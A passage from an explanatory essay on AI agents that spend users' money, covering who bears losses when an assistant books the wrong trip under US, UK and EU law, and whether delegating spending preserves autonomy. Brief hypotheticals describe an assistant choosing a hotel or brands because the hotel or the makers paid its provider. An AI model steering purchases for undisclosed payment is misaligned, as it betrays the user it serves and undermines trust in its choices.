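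Goodwin says Article 4A covers all wires, including consumers', but courts have started to question that. Dryhurst and Mezzino (2026), in *BofA Ruling Opens Door To EFTA Online Wire Fraud Claims*, describe a Bank of America customer who took a video call from someone posing as bank staff. The caller took control of his phone and moved $106,000 to another bank. Bank of America denied his claims because it treated the transfers as wires, which it considered outside the Electronic Fund Transfer Act's (EFTA) limits on consumers' losses. According to the article's title, the ruling could allow such claims under the act. The case concerns a thief with no authority to move the money, so the ruling wouldn't necessarily help someone whose own assistant sent a wire by mistake.

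### Britain and the European Union

A British bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most £35 unless she was fraudulent or grossly negligent. The EU's limit is €50. As in America, the difficult question is whether a payment the assistant chose was authorized.

British and EU rules also require strong customer authentication for many online payments, which means checking the payer's identity in two independent ways and telling her the amount and the payee. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* notes that an assistant might reuse an earlier check or pay only shops the customer has listed as trusted. The article found no specific British guidance on who is liable when an agent over-orders or pays the wrong shop.

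Two older rules might help. In the UK and the EU, a customer who agrees to a card payment without knowing the exact amount has eight weeks to ask for a refund if the amount is more than she could reasonably have expected from her past spending. That might cover a $1,120 order of olive oil, if a court accepted that she hadn't agreed to the amount through her assistant. In Britain, a credit card company also shares the seller's liability for misdescribed or defective goods priced between £100 and £30,000, but this doesn't help if the goods match the order.

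EU travel law comes closer to covering an assistant's mistakes. Under the Package Travel Directive of 2015, a trader that has agreed to arrange the booking of a package is liable for errors made during the booking. That could include the provider of an assistant that books a family's flights and hotel, though the drafters had human travel agents and websites in mind. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from December 2026, expressly cover software, but they compensate only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not compensate the family for a week in the wrong hotel.

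### The $5,000 trip

Wagman gives an example that most of these rules handle badly. A user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent buys nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and picks a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a revised offer from the airline's software, not noticing that checked bags are no longer included. The user authorized every payment, and every company delivered what the agent ordered.

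Suppose the user is the teacher, travelling with her husband and two grandchildren. She had given the right dates and asked for a hotel near the beach. The hotel lets her move the booking to the right weekend, but she has to buy new flights at a higher price and rent a car to reach the beach.

| | The trip she asked for | What she ended up paying |
|---|---|---|
| Flights on the wrong weekend | $0 | $2,400 |
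| Flights on the right weekend, with bags | $2,500 | $2,800 |
| Hotel | $2,200 | $1,800 |
| Car | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $4,700 | $7,300 |

Her loss is the difference, $2,600. She can't reclaim the full $7,300, because she did get a holiday and would have paid $4,700 for the one she wanted.

| Whom she could claim from | Her best argument | The main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Her bank, if she used a debit card | The assistant exceeded its authority | She gave it the card |
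| Her card issuer, if she used a credit card | She didn't get what she had agreed to buy | The airline and hotel delivered what the assistant ordered |
| The airline | Its agent hid the loss of the bags | The offer may have shown the change |
| The provider, as a customer | The assistant ignored her dates | A cap on liability, perhaps $240 |
| The provider, as a fiduciary | It was careless, or a hotel paid it | A court must first decide that it is a fiduciary |

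The bank and the card issuer would probably both refuse to cover the loss. The airline has a good defence on the dates, since nobody told it which weekend the teacher wanted. Its defence on the bags would be weaker if its agent had described the new offer misleadingly. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the argument that the airline wasn't responsible for what its chatbot said. But the bags account for only a small part of the teacher's $2,600.

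An American airline that sells a ticket directly, at least a week before the flight, must either offer to hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or let the customer cancel within 24 hours of booking for a full refund. If the teacher's airline offers the refund, an immediate message from the assistant with the dates in large type could have let her recover the $2,400 without claiming against anyone.

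That leaves the provider. Her saved instructions would be strong evidence that the assistant got the dates wrong, but under a cap like the one in OpenAI's 2024 terms she would recover $240. *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (Hill, 2026) reports a New York enforcement attorney's warning that terms of service might not fully protect companies whose agents mishandle users' money, because users could bring product liability claims. But American courts often reject such claims when a product has caused only financial loss, as in the teacher's case.

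A fiduciary claim would help her most against the cap, if courts treated the cap as the SEC treats similar clauses. The provider would also have to account for what it did, so she could ask why the assistant chose that hotel. If the hotel had paid the provider a $90 commission without her informed consent, the provider would owe her the $90 even if the hotel had been perfect. If the assistant chose the hotel because of the commission, she could also claim any resulting loss. Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no share of Wallet purchases at launch, so she would have no commission to recover from OpenAI. A fiduciary claim based only on carelessness would be worth $2,600, the same as an ordinary claim with no cap.

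Her claim would be weaker if she had only asked for "a nice family trip next month", because the provider could say that the weekend and the hotel were reasonable guesses. Goodwin's article gives a harder example, a connecting flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. Few users would think to forbid that, and a careful travel agent wouldn't book it. The duty of care handles this case better than checking whether an instruction was broken, because a court can ask what a competent booker would have noticed.

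### What courts and officials have said

No American court appears to have decided who pays when a shopping agent stays within its spending limit but buys the wrong thing. Hill (2026), in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, reports that financial lawyers expect litigation over how far existing consumer law applies. National Law Review reports that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and indicated that the law on authorization and liability may need clarifying.

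Public statements, which do not bind courts, have been less consistent. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". In November, a senator asked a Treasury nominee who should pay if a rogue agent moved a consumer's money, and she declined to take a position (FedScoop, *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*). At a banking conference that month, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026).

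### Who should pay

Leaving the loss with the user is the simplest rule, and the banks' terms roughly do this. The user chose the assistant and wrote the instructions, and if she bears the losses from vague instructions, she has a reason to write clearer ones. But she can't inspect or repair the model. If a fault costs users $10 million in total and would cost the provider $1 million to fix, a provider that bears none of the losses has no reason to fix it except its reputation.

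Making the provider pay for mistakes would give it a reason to fix their causes, and the provider could spread the remaining cost across its users. If one trip in 500 went wrong and cost $2,600, covering every trip would add $5.20 to the price of each, before administrative costs. However, users would have less reason to be careful, and some would blame the assistant for purchases they merely regretted. A provider worried about such claims might go back to asking users to approve every purchase. Making users pay the first $50 of each claim would discourage trivial complaints, but they would still pay for most small grocery mistakes.

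American law already protects careless consumers from some losses. Congress limited consumers' losses on electronic payments in 1978, when the technology was new, and the Consumer Bankers Association credits those limits with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to cards. Users may need similar confidence before they let software spend without asking them.

Wagman suggests putting the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). For the wrong weekend, that is the provider, because ordinary software can compare the booked dates with the requested ones for less than a cent. The teacher would need a minute or two to reread the booking, and the airline didn't know which dates she wanted. For the dispute about the bags, it is the airline, which could have shown their removal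 clearly.

Card networks used this approach when they introduced chip cards. In the United States, card issuers had usually paid for counterfeit card fraud in shops. From October 2015, the shop bore the loss if the customer had a chip card and the shop couldn't read the chip. Visa reported that by March 2019, counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at shops that had upgraded. Some criminals moved to online fraud, where a chip doesn't help, so total fraud fell by less than that figure suggests.

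The chip rule was easy to apply because anyone could check whether a shop had a chip reader. Lawyers might need a long time to decide who could most easily have prevented a bad holiday. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* predicts that many disputes will depend on whether anyone can prove what the user told the agent to do.

A rule for agents could be similarly simple. The provider would pay if a purchase broke a recorded term of the user's mandate, or if it had kept no record of the mandate. The seller would pay if the goods didn't match its description, and the user would bear the loss if she had just changed her mind. Like the chip rule, this would reward companies for adopting safer technology, such as signed mandates and payment checks that run outside the model. The objection is that providers would record only terms that software can check, such as dates and prices, and leave users to pay for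 the agent's poor judgment. Some version of the duty of care would still have to cover mistakes like the one-hour connection.

The companies involved may not agree on such a rule on their own. In September, six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, called the current allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). The Consumer Bankers Association thinks new legislation is unlikely soon and suggests private rules that would bind developers, shops and banks. Wagman doubts that private rules will settle liability, because each company writing them would want someone else to pay.

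The chip rule partly answers her doubt. Visa and Mastercard could impose it because they didn't bear the fraud losses and both banks and shops needed their networks. They already set conditions for agents that pay by card, so they could add a rule on who pays for an agent's mistakes. That rule wouldn't cover bank transfers or stablecoins, so a provider could avoid the cost by steering its users towards those.

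## Whether delegating money decisions preserves autonomy

An AI assistant could reduce its user's autonomy even if its provider repaid every financial loss. Suppose the assistant buys good food, sensible clothes and well-chosen presents, all at fair prices. Its user has lost no money, but she may have stopped deciding how she lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by one's own reasons and motives, free from manipulation and other distorting forces.

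Anyone who hands over decisions seems to give up some autonomy. For investments, though, there is a good argument that she gains some.

### What a money manager frees people to do

Dagan and Hannes (2014), in *Managing Our Money*, argue that the law of trustees and other money managers exists to increase people's autonomy. They treat autonomy as self-authorship, the ability to choose among worthwhile life plans and pursue them. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they add that autonomy requires an adequate range of options that differ in important ways. Being able to safely entrust money to someone else adds a valuable option.

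Delegating helps the teacher in two ways. She gets the use of skills she doesn't have, for a task that affects her old age, her family or a cause she wants to support after she dies. She also gets back the time and attention the task would have taken. She makes fewer decisions, but more of them concern projects she values in themselves. Managing her own $400,000 properly might take five hours a week of reading about bonds. With a manager, she can spend those hours teaching her grandson the piano.

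The argument requires that the teacher can delegate safely, because she would get little of her time back if she had to check every trade. Dagan and Hannes therefore defend a strict duty of loyalty. They reject Easterbrook and Fischel's view that fiduciary duties are ordinary contract terms, partly because treating disloyalty as only a breach of contract could weaken the stigma that helps keep managers honest when clients can't watch them. By the same reasoning, an assistant whose provider accepts no duty of loyalty frees less of its user's attention than it seems to, because a careful user has to keep checking it.

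Dagan and Hannes also assume that managing money is a means to something else. They call the relationship with a money manager "purely instrumental" because clients care about their fortunes, not the manager's virtues. In a marriage, by contrast, trust is part of what makes the relationship valuable.

### Adopting somebody else's ends

In *The Fiduciary Obligation as the Adoption of Ends*, Laby (2008) explains how one person can decide for another without replacing her purposes. He argues that a fiduciary must find out what the principal wants and treat her goals as his own, a view the SEC later borrowed. If her instructions are ambiguous, he must use what he knows to interpret them as she would have wished, and he must not exploit loopholes for his own benefit. A manager who knows that the teacher fears large losses must not respond to a request for "income" by buying the riskiest, highest-interest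 bonds.

Laby bases this on Immanuel Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty, such as the duty not to make false promises, requires or forbids a particular act. An imperfect duty requires a person to adopt an end, such as other people's happiness, but leaves some latitude in how to pursue it. Laby thinks fiduciaries have an imperfect duty, which is why courts don't expect them to be right every time.

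One of his examples is a 1968 case in which a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball team complained that the owner, Philip Wrigley, was losing money by refusing to hold night games. The court found for Wrigley because it wasn't convinced that his motives went against the company's interests, though it suggested it might have disagreed with his decision.

Laby admits that this leaves a puzzle, since nobody can force another person to adopt an end. But a court can ask how someone who had adopted the principal's ends would have acted, and a reviewer could judge an assistant's purchases the same way.

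The argument assumes that the principal already has goals and that the fiduciary can discover them. This is usually close enough to true for investments. The teacher can say that she wants $1,500 a month and couldn't stand to lose more than a tenth of her savings, and many portfolios would suit her.

One way to tell means from ends is to ask whether the principal would mind if the delegate replaced one choice with another that cost the same and worked as well. The teacher wouldn't mind which of two equally safe bonds paid her income, so the choice between them is about means. She would mind if the delegate replaced her grandson's piano lessons with riding lessons, even at the same price, because she wants him to play the piano.

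Many decisions fall between choosing an end and choosing the means to it, because they determine what the end involves. Someone who asks for "a good present for my sister" has chosen an end, but somebody still has to decide what would count as good. Some philosophers call this specifying an end, and household spending involves much more of it than investing does.

### Two people who delegate

Feminist philosophers developed several of the leading accounts of autonomy while trying to understand people who seem to choose their own subordination. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, describes the problem as explaining "the choice not to choose". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses a well-known example, Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city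 for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and nobody forces her to live this way.

Someone who delegates all his spending chooses not to make those decisions himself, though a loyal assistant at least defers to him. Two cases show what difference the accounts make. A teacher gives a manager full discretion over her $400,000 of retirement savings. A nurse who works nights and has two children gives an assistant his whole household budget of $3,500 a month. The assistant pays the bills and chooses the food, clothes, presents and charities.

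Procedural accounts define autonomy by how a person arrives at a choice. Marilyn Friedman holds that people are autonomous when they act on wants they have reflected on and endorsed. The reflection needn't be conscious or elaborate, and people may endorse dependence as well as self-reliance. John Christman adds the condition that people would not feel alienated from a desire if they thought about how they came to have it.

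The teacher passes both tests if she has thought about what she wants from a manager. The nurse can also pass Friedman's test if he considers what he is giving up and decides he would rather spend the time with his children.

The nurse may find Christman's test harder to pass as the years go by. Suppose he comes to like the brands the assistant buys, then learns that it chose them because their makers paid the provider. If he would then reject the taste, it isn't authentically his, even though he had endorsed it every day until then.

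The nurse's tastes could also narrow without any dishonesty. Jon Elster describes a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides it never wanted them, a process he calls adaptive preference formation. If the assistant never finds decent bread, the nurse may stop wanting it without noticing. Friedman thinks an adapted preference can still be autonomous if it reflects what the person really cares about, but other philosophers disagree.

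Weak substantive accounts of autonomy add a condition about how people regard themselves. Paul Benson requires people to see themselves as competent to answer to others for what they do. Carolyn McLeod requires them to trust their own competence and integrity, and that trust must fit the facts. Benson gives the example of a doctor who treats his excitable wife as mentally unstable. She trusts his expertise and loses confidence in her own judgment and worth, although she can still reason well.

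The teacher can admit that her manager knows more about bonds without losing any autonomy. She correctly doubts her own ability to pick bonds, but she still sees herself as the right person to decide what the money is for.

The nurse is in a weaker position. If the assistant keeps telling him how much he would have wasted by shopping for himself, he may come to believe that he can't run a home. If he had managed well for years before, McLeod would call that self-distrust unjustified. One way to check whether he still has his own reasons for spending is to imagine his sister asking why he gave $200 to a particular charity. "The assistant picked it" would explain the payment without giving a reason of his own, as "I told it to find charities that prevent malaria" would.

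Strong substantive accounts hold that some choices aren't autonomous because of their content. Hill says the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy because she fails to respect herself as a moral equal. The nurse hasn't chosen to be anyone's inferior, so it isn't clear that he lacks autonomy by this standard.

Marina Oshana's account is more demanding about delegation. She holds that to be autonomous, people must actually have power and authority over the important matters in their lives, however happy they are without it. In her view, the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy because she is subservient, whether or not she wants to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this account from strong substantive accounts in the strict sense, because Oshana sets conditions on people's circumstances but not on what they want. She still agrees with those accounts that endorsing an arrangement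 isn't enough.

How much control Oshana requires depends on which matters are important. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* quotes her on choices "significant to the direction of one's life". The teacher still makes most of those choices. Her manager picks the securities, but she decides how much risk to take, when to withdraw money and what to do with it. As Laby points out, a fiduciary controls the principal's affairs once he starts work, so the teacher's control over the portfolio itself is mostly limited to setting the manager's goals and dismissing him.

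The nurse has given up more. A single dinner doesn't affect the direction of his life, but what his children eat for ten years might, and so might which people and causes he supports. He still decides where to work, where to live and how to bring up his children. Diana Meyers calls control over such major life decisions programmatic autonomy and distinguishes it from control over particular situations. On Oshana's view, the nurse has therefore lost some autonomy, but far less than a feudal serf, her example of someone whose lord controls even the routine parts of his life.

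Critics object that telling a competent adult he lacks autonomy is disrespectful when he has thought about his situation and approves of it. The objection has some force in the nurse's case, since he gave up shopping to spend time with his children. Catriona Mackenzie suggests reducing the disagreement by treating the accounts as describing different dimensions of autonomy. The nurse could then have good judgment and confidence in it but less control over his daily life. He might also reasonably accept that loss, for example while recovering from an operation. Oshana accepts that other considerations can override our commitment to autonomy.

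### Spending the power to choose

The strongest objection to comparing the teacher with the nurse is that, whatever her manager buys and sells, she ends up with money. She can later spend it on piano lessons, a new kitchen or a gift to her old school. If he does his job well, she has more choices than before.

A spending assistant uses up that power. Each month it spends the nurse's $3,500 on particular dinners, coats and birthday presents, which make up a large part of how his family lives. Through spending, people decide what to eat, whom to give to, what to support and sometimes what to become, as when someone pays for an evening course in Italian or buys a first pair of running shoes.

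The latitude Laby allows a fiduciary therefore has different effects in the two cases. A manager who chooses between two safe bonds doesn't change the teacher's ends, but an assistant asked to buy "a good present for my sister" also decides what a good present is. Even a loyal and careful assistant could make a decision that the nurse had reason to make himself.

Dagan and Hannes defend delegation only for money that serves a person's welfare. The legal theorist Paul Miller offers a single theory for all fiduciaries, whether they look after someone's wealth or, for a person without legal capacity, aspects of her personality. Dagan and Hannes reply that these interests are too different for the law to assume one principle governs them all. Choosing a charity or a style of dress is closer to an aspect of personality, so their argument doesn't automatically cover it.

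People may also need to practise choosing. Meyers thinks autonomy depends on skills of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction, which people develop by using them. The nurse might discover in a bookshop that he wants to learn about birds, and he would lose that chance if he never went. However, the philosophers don't show that delegating purchases weakens these skills. Someone who makes difficult decisions all night on a hospital ward may get plenty of practice there.

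### Routine, instructions and ethical investing

A defender of the assistant can reply that much spending is routine. Few people express themselves through their choice of bin bags, and on Friedman's account a choice can be a person's own without much deliberation. This is convincing for individual purchases but less so for all of them together, because small routines add up to a way of living. For example, a family that eats ready meals every night has stopped cooking together, even though no single meal matters.

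A better reply is that users can state their ends and delegate only the means. The nurse could ask for vegetarian dinners that the children will eat, for under $250 a week, with no more than two ready meals. The assistant would then choose recipes and brands much as the teacher's manager chooses bonds. It would have to fill any gap in the instructions as the nurse would have wished.

This works less well for a sofa or a present. He may not know which one is right until he sees it, and his old receipts are an unreliable guide to what he wants.

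Even a perfect record of someone's ends could cause trouble, because people sometimes have reason to change them. Benson describes an 18-year-old student who does well in her studies and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards and spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. An assistant that adopted her ends would book her next treatment on time and find her a discount, while a friend might ask whether she enjoyed any of it.

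If the assistant refused to book, it would replace her view of a good life with its provider's, which is the kind of interference that procedural theorists want to prevent. It could instead show her what she had spent over the year and ask whether she wanted to continue. She could then endorse the habit or drop it, and either decision would be more clearly her own.

Investing also differs less from spending than the objection suggests, because it can express values too. Some clients bar tobacco shares or state sustainability preferences, and others keep shares in a family firm out of loyalty, even though selling them would be safer. For these clients, the relationship with a money manager is not purely instrumental.

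But that doesn't make spending any safer to delegate. When an investment decision involves the client's values, a good manager asks about them and follows her answer, and he uses his own judgment for the rest of the portfolio. How investment managers work therefore supports leaving the choice of goals to the person whose money it is.

### From the electricity bill to charity

How much the nurse gives up depends on what the assistant buys. The table assumes that he used to put 200 hours a year into five kinds of spending and now delegates all five completely.

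| Spending | Hours a year | What the assistant decides | How much of the choice of ends he hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility bills | 12 | When and how to pay | Almost none |
| Groceries | 150 | Shops, brands and what the family eats | A little for staples, more for shared meals |
| Clothes | 24 | What he and the children wear | A moderate amount, and most of it for special occasions |
| Gifts | 12 | What to give, and perhaps to whom | Most |
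| Charitable donations | 2 | Whom to help | Nearly all, unless he names the cause |

Utility bills are the easiest case because the family has already used the electricity and the supplier has set the amount. Millions of people already pay them automatically and lose no control that they care about. The nurse would hand over a small choice of ends only if he wanted renewable power and the assistant could also choose the supplier.

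Buying groceries is mostly a choice of means, but how much so depends on the item and the household. He wouldn't mind which flour the assistant bought, though he might mind if it replaced his mother's Friday soup with something equally nutritious. He could keep that choice by planning one or two meals a week himself.

Clothes are harder to delegate because they affect how other people see the wearer. The nurse can delegate plain socks and replacement uniforms without much thought, but not a suit for his brother's wedding. The children's clothes are also difficult, because his 14-year-old daughter has her own goals, and by handing over her wardrobe he would be delegating a choice that should be partly hers.

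Part of a gift's value comes from who chose it. Suppose a man's sister learns that his assistant remembered her birthday, picked out a scarf and wrote the card. She may value the scarf less than if he had chosen it, so the assistant can't fully replace his choice even if it has better taste. He could decide on a scarf himself and let the assistant find one and have it delivered. The value of choosing a gift personally is a second reason, besides protecting his property, to leave gifts out of an assistant's general authority, as the Uniform Power of Attorney Act does for human agents.

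For donations, choosing whom to help is almost the whole decision. If the nurse tells the assistant to give $100 a month to "good causes", the assistant has to decide which causes are good. He delegates much less of the decision if he can state a precise goal. A donor who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible for each dollar may sensibly let experts choose the charities, as some people already do by giving to a fund whose staff choose the grants. For that donor, delegating donations would be more like delegating grocery shopping than delegating the choice of gifts.

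Delegating only the bills and groceries would free 162 of the 200 hours, or 81%. Adding gifts and donations would free 14 more. The hours are invented, but few people spend more time on donations than on food. Dagan and Hannes's argument for delegation is therefore weakest for gifts and donations, where the nurse would hand over the most. He would save very little time, and he might well have spent it on something he values for its own sake, such as thinking about what his sister would like.

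### What the power to cancel adds

The nurse can switch his assistant off, which seems to answer many of these worries. How much it helps depends on which account of autonomy one accepts.

On procedural accounts of autonomy, being able to cancel gives a person who delegates money decisions regular chances to reconsider, so staying is some evidence that he still endorses the arrangement. The evidence is weak if he stays without checking, as many investment clients do. His autonomy also doesn't strictly require being able to cancel. In Friedman's view, a person may on reflection put other things ahead of his own future autonomy, although she regards people who do so as less autonomous than those who don't.

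On weak substantive accounts of autonomy, the nurse's right to cancel helps only if he believes he could manage without the assistant. The doctor's wife in Benson's example was free to disagree with her husband, but she had stopped trusting herself to do it. After five years without planning a meal or a budget, the nurse might not trust himself to cancel.

For Oshana, revocability matters because it affects how much power the nurse really has. In her example, a newly freed prisoner who would prefer to go back to prison is autonomous, provided he can reason competently, because he is free. Similarly, the nurse could hope never to enter a shop again and still be autonomous, provided he really could take over. Saved cards, subscriptions and other practical barriers to leaving would count against his autonomy. But Oshana requires actual control over one's life, and it is debatable whether someone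 who could take control next month has it today.

Revoking the delegation also helps much less with past spending than with past investments. If the teacher dismisses her manager after ten years, she gets back whatever the account is worth and can use it as she chooses. The nurse's assistant will have spent $420,000 by then, and cancelling won't return any of it. He can start choosing his children's presents, but he will have missed ten years of choosing them. For decisions like these, keeping the choice from the start protects him better than being able to reclaim it later.
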